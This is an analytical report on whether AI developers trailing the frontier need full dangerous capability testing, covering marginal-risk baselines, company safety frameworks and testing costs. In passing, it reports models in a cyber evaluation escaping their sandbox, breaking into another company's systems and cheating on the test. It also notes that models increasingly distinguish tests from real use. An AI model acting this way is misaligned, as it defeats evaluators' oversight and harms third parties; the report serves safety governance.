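# Whether AI developers behind the frontier need full dangerous capability testing

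## What dangerous capability testing involves and which developers trail

Dangerous capability testing measures whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. The tests range from automatically graded question sets to laboratory trials with more than a hundred participants. Researchers and companies disagree about how much testing a developer should have to do when more capable models than its own are already on the market.

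Amazon's Ergo is one example of a model behind the frontier. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) announced its release on 1 December as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. The leading models are hosted, so users reach them only through servers that the developer or a partner controls. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Ergo scored between Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models and their previous ones. It solved 65.4% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies' previous models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 40.8% and 55.3%.

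One option is to require a developer behind the frontier only to run a few benchmarks over a few days and point out that people can already use a stronger model. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The other option is to require all the testing that the leading developers do.

### What the tests measure

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice among the large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists what tests usually cover: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and AI research that a model carries out by itself. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it.

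*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill is therefore not automatically dangerous, and whether it is depends on who uses the model. A novice who wants to make a pathogen lacks knowledge, practice, materials and a laboratory, and a chatbot can help with the knowledge but cannot supply the materials. A well-equipped laboratory already has most of what it needs and may gain mainly speed. Testers therefore want to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a given person's chance of completing a harmful task.

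In biology and chemistry, testers check whether a model has specialist knowledge and can work out why an experiment failed. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that frontier models beat experts at some of this troubleshooting. Even with good advice, someone would still have to do the physical work of making a weapon. A cyberattack requires no such work because it happens entirely on computers, so a test can come fairly close to a real attack. Testers put the model in an isolated network and see whether it finds and exploits a flaw. To test autonomy, they give the model long programming or research tasks and compare its results with those of human experts.

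Developers interpret test results by comparing them with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they say stronger safeguards are required. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Some companies' frameworks name the safeguards for each threshold, while others call for a second assessment to determine the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

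Companies sometimes add safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Testing quality matters a great deal under this rule, because a developer needs good evidence to rule out such help.

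### The ladder of methods

The lowest level of testing is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software marks. One common set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers knowledge related to what a malicious person might look for in biology, chemistry and computer security. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a developer can finish this kind of testing within days. The developer learns little more than whether the new model ranks above or below earlier ones. The link between a score and real harm is indirect, developers seldom check that a benchmark measures what they think it does, and a benchmark no longer separates the best models once they score near the maximum. Two companies may also run the same benchmark differently and get scores that can't be compared.

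At the next level, specialists build tasks around a particular obstacle. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a pathogen, they write problems that only someone with that skill could solve, give them to human experts for comparison, and see how the model does. If a novice with the model still performs far below expert level, the developer can argue that the obstacle remains. The Forum estimates that this testing takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if the first findings look bad. The estimate starts when the testers receive the model, so it excludes the time spent writing the tasks.

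This method can fail because the experts may pick the wrong obstacle. A model that fails at devising new biological threats might still help with a step that nobody tested. Testers also tend to examine one model at a time, though an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for execution.

Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with real tools, carry the risk that the model will act outside the test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Anyone who tests a strong model properly now has to pay for containment as well.

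Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving one group of people the model and another only ordinary resources, such as the internet, and comparing how they do. CSIS describes two such studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% with the model.) The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants using frontier models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

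Knowing how to do the work did not mean being able to do it, so a developer that had run only the written study would have drawn a more alarming conclusion than one that had run only the trial. The trial's null result could also have missed a real effect. Suppose half the participants had the model and one in twenty of the others succeeded. A trial of that size would probably detect a rise to one in five, but would usually miss a rise to one in ten. Trials like this are also biased towards overstating the risk, because organisers who provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal remove obstacles that a real attacker would face.

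The Forum calls such studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to comparable models. This concession is important for a company behind the frontier because it would let the company rely on a trial that somebody else paid for.

Government institutes, specialist firms and contracted experts can use any of these methods to test a model from outside the company. Outsiders bring knowledge that a developer may lack, particularly in weapons-related fields, and have less reason to want the model to pass. Most frontier developers separate their testers from the teams that build the models, but both groups work for the company that wants to launch the model. But outsiders can test only what the developer gives them access to, and a rushed test of a restricted version of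 the model may reveal less than a careful internal test.

Full testing means the most thorough testing that leading developers do: expert-built tasks, studies with human participants, outside testers, and a serious effort to draw out everything the model can do. Light testing means running a few automated benchmarks or relying on results for other models. The Forum regards light testing as often sufficient for models below the frontier. It says that, after an early screening, developers typically skip the assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier.

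A developer can use light comparative testing to justify a release in two ways. It can show that its model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. Or it can show that its model is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, and then apply similar safeguards. The two are easy to confuse. If a company cleared an older model without safeguards but released a newer one only with filters and monitoring, a rival's model that scores between them is behind the frontier, but that alone does not show it is safe to release without safeguards.

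### Why a low score may mislead

Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do during a test. Testers try different prompts, let the model reason for longer, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, check its work and try again. They may also train it further on the dangerous task. Many also test a version that refuses less often, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to.

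Better scaffolding can greatly improve a model's test results. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited a common type of memory flaw in 5% of cases. With better scaffolding, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them when allowed repeated attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might need less help of this kind. Their general point still holds. Tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the way to bring it out.

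For misuse by people, I don't think that is quite as damning as it sounds.

Testers only have to find what an attacker could find, and an amateur with a jailbreak will not get more out of a model than a competent team with a version that doesn't refuse requests. A model's full capability matters more when the attacker is a state, or when the worry is a model acting on its own. Tests can also miss capabilities because users keep discovering better prompts and tools for months after a release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which is another reason to doubt a reassuring score.

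Poor elicitation can also make a developer look further behind than it is. If a company tests its own model with simple prompts and compares the result with a leader's carefully elicited score, part of the gap comes from the difference in testing.

### Frontier, lag and trailing developers

The frontier is the set of most capable models publicly available at a given date, excluding models that a company uses only internally. A trailing developer is one whose best model is less capable than the frontier. Its lag is the time between a frontier model's release and the release of a trailing model that matches it on a stated measure. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo has matched GPT-5.5, so the lag behind GPT-5.5 is the time between their release dates. Ergo has not yet matched Opus 5.5 on these tasks, so the lag behind Opus 5.5 is still growing.

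The words "on a stated measure" matter, as a selection of the scores that Amazon published shows. All are percentages.

| Model | Amazon's private software tasks | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.3 | 69.2 | 6.3 |
| Ergo | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
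| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 28.1 | 56.6 | 1.0 |

Ergo does not meaningfully trail on DeepSWE, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score in the table. Both are far behind on the science tasks. None of these columns measures help with a weapon, and a developer that lags in general ability may not lag in one dangerous domain. Specialised models are the clearest cases. In research that CSIS dates to early August 2026, scientists used models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 that worked. The work took expert researchers and a great deal of screening, but a model of that kind could deserve a biologist's attention even if it came last on every coding benchmark. The Forum makes an exception for such models where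 developers use training compute to decide what to assess.

Mistral, the French developer, is the clearest example of a trailing developer in late 2026, because its Large 4 scores below GPT-5.5 in all three columns. Amazon moved quickly but is behind the leaders on most measures. In July it was dropping most of its earlier Nova models to concentrate on a single new one (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). An analyst said that Ergo keeps the company competitive but "doesn't leapfrog anyone" (quoted in Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). The Chinese open-weight developers, including the makers of Kimi and GLM, trail on the private software tasks and in science, by amounts that vary widely between companies.

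Meta is at or near the frontier with one model and trails with another. In October, fourteen months after it began rebuilding its AI work, it released Muse Wonder, a hosted model. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Wonder behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and similar to the best from OpenAI and Google. Days after that release, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which is well behind.

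SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, shows how quickly a trailing developer can catch up. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reported that the model scored 5 points higher on the benchmarking firm's index than Grok 4.5, released little more than a month earlier, and matched OpenAI's best model of the time. A testing rule that exempted SpaceXAI in July because it trailed would have needed rewriting by the middle of August. In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reported that the next version beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in electrical engineering, 64.0% to 56.4%, but was well behind it on long terminal tasks, 38.0% to 57.9%.

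## The case for lighter testing

A company in Mistral's position can argue that its new model offers an attacker nothing they could not already get elsewhere. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. The model is less capable, at the harmful task in question, than models already available.
2. Someone seeking harmful help would use the better model.
3. So the weaker model adds little risk.
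4. Testing is worth its cost only where it could change a decision on safeguards.

Therefore light testing suffices. The developer has to confirm that its model is behind, and can stop there.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. If the release adds little risk whatever the full tests find, no result would give the developer a reason to add safeguards, and by premise 4 the tests are not worth running.

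The case for lighter testing depends heavily on whether attackers can get help from a stronger model that is already available. If that model reliably refuses to help them, it is no substitute for the weaker one, so the argument works best when the stronger model is open-weight or people can easily get around its refusals.

Premise 4 is the usual test of whether information is worth buying. Full testing is worth its cost, c, when p × s × H is greater than c. Here p is the chance that testing leads the developer to add safeguards, H is the harm those safeguards would prevent if no other model existed, and s is the share of that harm that would not happen anyway with someone else's model. In an invented example, c is $2 million, p is 10%, and H is $100 million. With no rival model, s is 1 and testing prevents $10 million of harm on average. If 95% of the harm would happen anyway, testing prevents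 only $500,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer should skip it.

The break-even value of s in this example is 20%, so the argument holds even if a fair number of attackers stick with the weaker model. It is much weaker when the stakes are higher. If H is $10 billion, full testing is worth its cost once 0.2% of the harm depends on the weaker model, and nobody can predict attackers' choices that precisely.

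This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Premises 1 to 3 draw on the reasons companies give for comparing themselves with competitors, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a closely related argument. It argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and that the releases that most need intensive evaluation are those that exceed the closed frontier. Premise 4 and the conclusion match the Frontier Model Forum's account of how developers already treat models well below the frontier.

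Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. The thirteen included xAI but not Mistral. They found a comparison with competitors' models in six companies' frameworks. xAI's was not one of the six, and they counted Amazon's because of a rather vague phrase.

Other fields use similar reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new risk. European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues, who give both examples, add that virus research, unlike frontier AI, is strictly regulated.

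### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Companies find marginal risk easier to measure because there is little evidence for estimating the absolute probability of catastrophes, which are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

A limit on risk can also be marginal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a rule means little unless it specifies the baseline from which the increase is measured.

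Suppose a novice attempting a dangerous laboratory procedure succeeds 8% of the time with a trailing developer's new model. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the internet and books | 2% | 6 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 3% | 5 points |
| The developer's own previous model | 5% | 3 points |
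| A competitor's stronger model | 10% | Nothing |

Against the no-AI baseline the model quadruples the novice's chances. Against the competitor's model it looks harmless.

All four baselines are in use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert feedback, and then estimates how much the models add. This works for attacks by people, but it does not work for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, because those cannot happen without AI and so have no such baseline. The argument for lighter testing has the same limit. It is about people choosing between tools, so premise 2 has no bearing on what a model might do by itself.

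Anthropic's current threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses the 2023 baseline. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with the earlier version. Studies of human uplift usually compare a model with internet search, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a comparison with other available models could be more useful for assessing the marginal risk of a particular release. It also warns that this baseline rises with every release.

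*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only 2023-level technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already on the market. Developers are inconsistent in their policies about which one they mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds a mix of baselines, and cites a warning by Alaga and Chen that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise unnoticed.

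The argument for lighter testing depends on using a post-AI baseline, and there is a decent case for doing so. A trailing developer controls only its own release. If it holds its model back, the stronger models stay on the market. The no-AI baseline measures how dangerous AI has become, which is important for a government to know, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that release would change.

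*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The steps are to name the threat and who is behind it, establish how much risk already exists, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. The paper applies this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. Kapoor and colleagues stress that this does not make the six studies wrong, but that none is enough by itself to show that open models have increased the risk.

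They also worked through two examples with opposite results, which shows that a marginal analysis won't always find that a model adds little risk. Open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. But open models added a great deal of risk for fake sexual images of real people, because once somebody had tuned an image model to depict a particular person, others could produce such pictures without the skill needed to make them in Photoshop.

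The judgement about software flaws has held up poorly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. Astra is a hosted model, whereas Kapoor and colleagues were judging the open models of early 2024. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that progress would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A developer that relies on a marginal risk analysis has to redo it as those assumptions change.

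The framework gives a trailing developer only limited support for lighter testing. A benchmark score that shows a lag is some evidence for the fourth of its six steps, but the developer would still have to complete the other five. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their method covers only known risks. Light testing is poorly suited to finding new ones.

They do lend premise 2 some support. They think nobody should assume a closed model is safer just because it is closed, since its safeguards can fail. If people can get round a leading model's safeguards, that model is available to them, and a weaker one adds less to what they can already do.

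### The reasoning in company safety frameworks

Several companies use parts of this reasoning in their published safety frameworks, the documents in which they set thresholds and promise safeguards. They mostly apply it to the safeguards a model needs or to the definition of a threshold, and none of the clauses described here excuses a developer from testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve such documents and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. It also found that most companies use noncommittal phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to predict from the text what a company would do.

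Meta once took this argument furthest. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in 2025, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that model. On a literal reading, a model behind the frontier could hardly ever reach this threshold, because an attacker could carry out the same plan with a stronger model.

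Meta changed this on 8 April 2026, when *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the new framework, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, and Meta must then show that its safeguards work before release. "Uniquely enable" now appears only in part of the definition of the critical level. The baseline has also changed, and an outcome is now in scope only if people could not bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. A Meta model can therefore count as high-risk even if a rival's model would have helped the attacker just as much.

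Meta still compares each model with similar ones, its own and other companies', to anticipate which assessments the model will need. It also exempts weak models from the harder cyber tests. If a model's success rate with ten attempts per task is below 75% in every category of simple hacking challenges, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and does not test the model on realistic attacks against defended networks. But this exemption depends on the model's own score, not its rank among competitors.

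Microsoft's framework of February 2025 considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over available tools and information, which explicitly include open-weight models. Microsoft makes this comparison after the capability evaluation to help decide what level the model has reached. Amazon's framework, from the same month, sets its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks at material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", with internet search as the example. Williams and colleagues think "existing tools" might include other models. Whether other models count would matter a lot for a model like Ergo, which may look dangerous compared with a search engine but unremarkable compared with Opus 5.5.

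Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, made no comparison with competitors. The second, in February 2025, made the company's adoption of the protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind dropped that condition in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, under which it may adjust the recommended level of security against theft of a model's parameters if publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security. The company also noted that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

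OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at one of OpenAI's two upper thresholds, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back this up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers marginal risk in its chapter on safeguards and the scope of testing in its chapter on measuring capabilities. It makes sense for testing to come first, because OpenAI cannot know which safeguards it would be lowering until it has tested its own model.

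OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was still using the existing thresholds in September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

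Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The first version, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen restrictions because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. An October 2024 update widened this exception, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the wider version. Under that version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

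Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic was committed to bringing its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

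The new policy also attaches conditions to the use of marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors' models pose the risk anyway, it must explain this in its regular risk report. The report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic still promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to report evaluations for every model in scope.

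OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's earlier one both concern a rival that has crossed a dangerous capability threshold with weaker safeguards. A trailing developer can easily show that its rival's model is capable enough, since that model is better than its own. Showing that the rival's safeguards are weaker is harder. A company behind Anthropic, for example, would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards are weaker even though Anthropic uses classifiers and access controls to block help with weapons.

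Even if that worked, the clauses would only support weaker safeguards. The developer would still need premise 4 to justify lighter testing. GovAI's researchers doubt that companies can make such comparisons reliably, and worry that the practice will gradually weaken standards across the industry.

### Cost, scarce testers and proportionality

The expense of full testing depends mostly on how hard the testers try. Under Meta's procedure for open-weight models, for example, testers train the model further in the dangerous domain and let it run on agent tasks until it reaches its length limit or stops improving. Then they read the transcripts for failures that an attacker could easily fix. Studies with human participants add to this work.

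Full testing takes money and the time of experienced testers, who are scarce. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. If a leading company faced this tradeoff with its own models, requiring full testing of every release behind the frontier could well make testing worse overall.

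Outside testers are even harder to find. Anthropic wants reviewers for its risk reports who know how dangerous capability tests can mislead, have no financial interest in the company and do not depend on it for their survival. It calls this review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. Meta says the work must involve government officials for certain catastrophic risks, because they have the necessary knowledge. A specialist who spends two weeks testing a model well behind the frontier can't spend them on the next Astra. I think this shortage is a stronger argument for lighter testing than cost, because it holds even if the only aim is to reduce risk.

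A uniform testing rule would burden small developers disproportionately. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost around $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A full assessment costing, say, $1 million would have added a sixth to that bill, but would add less than 0.2% to the cost of a $600 million training run. Some small developers might therefore stop releasing models under a uniform rule. That would be a loss, since Kapoor and colleagues credit open models with spreading innovation, helping science and weakening the hold of a few large companies.

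Anthropic accepts some of this. It recommends that whoever decides which developers must provide risk analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary compliance work, and notes that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. But a developer can be behind the frontier without being small. Amazon trails on most measures and can afford to test Ergo. A rule meant to protect small companies should be based on size or revenue, and Amazon would have to argue for lighter testing by citing the shortage of experts or the low risk that its model adds.

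Safeguards also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A developer that tests lightly saves the cost of the tests, and may also avoid paying for safeguards it never learns it needs. The second saving could easily be larger, which is a reason for caution when a company argues for light testing of its own model.

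## The case for testing to the leaders' standard

People who want every developer to test as thoroughly as the leaders begin by rejecting premise 4, the claim that testing is worth doing only where it could change a decision on safeguards. They argue that a developer has to find out what its model can do before deciding how much protection the model needs, and that it cannot claim its model adds nothing to what attackers can already get until it has tested the model.

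This report reconstructs both this position and the opposing one from other people's arguments. Much of this one comes from a GovAI brief by Williams and colleagues, which was about safeguards. It also draws on the researchers who objected when xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, but they were criticising a company that said it led the field.

### Testing before safeguards

Premise 1, that the model is behind others at the harmful task, is a claim about a dangerous capability, so only a dangerous capability test can support it. A developer that skips these tests on the grounds that its model is behind is assuming what the tests are needed to show.

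The objection is right, but it doesn't show that full testing is necessary. It applies to a developer that runs no relevant tests, or that cites its coding scores as evidence. But if a company gives its own model and a stronger one the same expert-built biology tasks, and its own does far worse, the company has good evidence for premise 1 without an uplift study or outside testers.

Premise 4 also depends on p, the chance that testing leads the developer to add safeguards, which the developer itself has to estimate before it runs the tests. It has a financial interest in a low estimate, because a high one commits it to paying for the tests.

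The premise also covers only one use of the results. Other developers need them too, because a company can compare its model with a competitor's only if somebody has tested the competitor's model well and published the scores. A company that tests lightly because a rival has tested thoroughly is relying on work that its own policy would not produce. If most developers did the same, even the leaders would know less about how much other companies' models could help an attacker.

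Testing can justify weaker safeguards as well as stronger ones. SpaceXAI argues that when a model refuses routine biological work, health workers and researchers have a harder time detecting outbreaks, and it considers this risk as serious as helping malicious users. A company with that view has good reason to test carefully, because it needs to know which requests are dangerous enough to block. The formula omits this benefit because it includes only the harm that added safeguards would prevent.

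### Absolute risk

A better reason for full testing is that a model that gives real help towards mass harm is dangerous even if another model does too. On this argument, a developer needs to know how much help its model gives, and comparing it with other models shows only where it ranks. The developer could learn that its model is well behind the best one and still not know whether a novice could use it to do something they couldn't do before.

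In the earlier invented example, a novice succeeds at a dangerous procedure 2% of the time without AI, 8% with the trailing developer's model and 10% with a competitor's stronger one. Suppose that when a company adds safeguards, they block the model's help completely.

| Who adds safeguards | The novice's best option | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The stronger model | 10% |
| Only the trailing developer | The stronger model | 10% |
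| Only the competitor | The trailing model | 8% |
| Both | No AI | 2% |

The trailing developer's safeguards achieve nothing by themselves and the competitor's achieve only 2 points, but together they achieve 8. If each company considers only what its own safeguards would achieve alone, the trailing developer will do nothing, and the competitor may decide that 2 points are not worth the effort.

Williams and colleagues make a similar point about legal liability. If someone has worked at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer, each mine's owner can argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference, given what the others did. Courts in some places would still hold all five owners liable.

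This argument is more convincing as advice to a regulator than to a single company. A regulator can set rules for both developers, so it can bring the novice's chances down from 10% to 2%. A trailing developer acting alone cannot, and its safeguards don't help until the competitor's improve. The competitor could improve them at any time, though, and a developer that has already tested will know that its model has become the novice's best option.

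"Absolute" is slightly misleading, because real help still means more help than somebody could get without AI. But that baseline does not rise when a competitor releases a stronger model.

### What a developer would have to verify

Williams and colleagues set out three things that a company must establish before it relies on a competitor's model to lower its own safeguards:

1. The competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold.
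2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Companies struggle with the first even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while it was still determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on model cards and press releases, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. The second is hard because companies keep some safeguards confidential and can reach the same level of protection with different techniques. For the third, a company has to decide how much extra risk is "meaningful", work out how far it can loosen each safeguard before exceeding that amount, and predict how attackers choose between models.

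Two of SpaceXAI's model cards, published a month apart, show how unreliable the first kind of comparison can be. Both report scores on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known software flaws.

| Model | July 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% |

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a zero because the model had refused every task. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) instead used results that SpaceXAI's competitors had published for versions without safeguards, and Grok 4.5 fell from a clear lead to second place.

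The July scores made competitors look weak, so a trailing developer that made this mistake would probably test more than it needed to. GovAI's researchers worry more that a company will overestimate a competitor and loosen its own safeguards as a result. The August scores are better, but they combine results from tests that different companies ran with different software, which could make competitors look either weaker or stronger than they are.

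The requirement to assess a competitor's capabilities applies directly to testing, because a developer cannot show that its model is behind a competitor's without accurate scores for both. The other two requirements apply once the developer also claims, as premise 3 does, that its model adds little risk.

The case for testing to the leaders' standard is strongest for risks from what models might do by themselves. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the chance. A weaker model probably adds a smaller chance, but the existence of a stronger model elsewhere doesn't reduce it. Developers behind the frontier therefore have little justification for testing autonomy less thoroughly.

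#### Aviation and virus research

Comparing risk with a competitor's is unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The airline analogy fits accidents better than misuse, because a second unsafe airline causes more crashes, whereas an attacker who already has a better model may ignore a weaker one.

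They make an exception for virus research, where such comparisons are tolerable because regulation is strict and someone outside the laboratory oversees the work. By contrast, a trailing AI developer that tests lightly is usually the only one judging how far behind it is.

#### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues think that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards even if every company made them accurately. Standards could fall suddenly if one company dropped its safeguards, because that would lower the baseline and let the others drop theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least responsible developer would then set the norm. Standards could also fall slowly if each company made a small increase in risk that looked acceptable by itself and nobody kept track of the total.

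Testing is less likely to collapse suddenly, at least on paper, because light testing for trailing developers still leaves the leader with a duty to test. But in practice the lead can be very small. On CyberGym in August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, GPT-5.5 81.8%, Grok 4.6 79.7% and Opus 4.8 78.1%. A rule that exempted every model below the top score would have exempted three of these four, although all four were within six points of each other.

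Whether capabilities can rise gradually without full testing depends on what developers compare their models with. Models that are worse than a fully tested one at everything don't raise the level of help available, however many there are. But suppose each developer compares its model with the last one that got an exemption, and treats a 2-point improvement as measurement error. After five releases, a model could be 10 points better than any that has been fully tested.

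Unlike skipping a test, removing a safeguard changes what attackers can get that same day. A company that skips a test but installs the leaders' safeguards anyway may be safer than one that tests fully and then does little, though the first company would still have to show that its safeguards work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on four developers' claims, says that some companies' protections against misuse of hosted models seem adequate when switched on, while others' are opaque and dubious. A developer that relies on safeguards in this way can spend less on measuring its model but has to spend more on attacking its own safeguards.

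### The dispute over Grok 4

In July 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 and said the model had set new records on academic and industry benchmarks. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company released it without a system card, the document in which leading companies describe a new model's abilities, limits and dangers.

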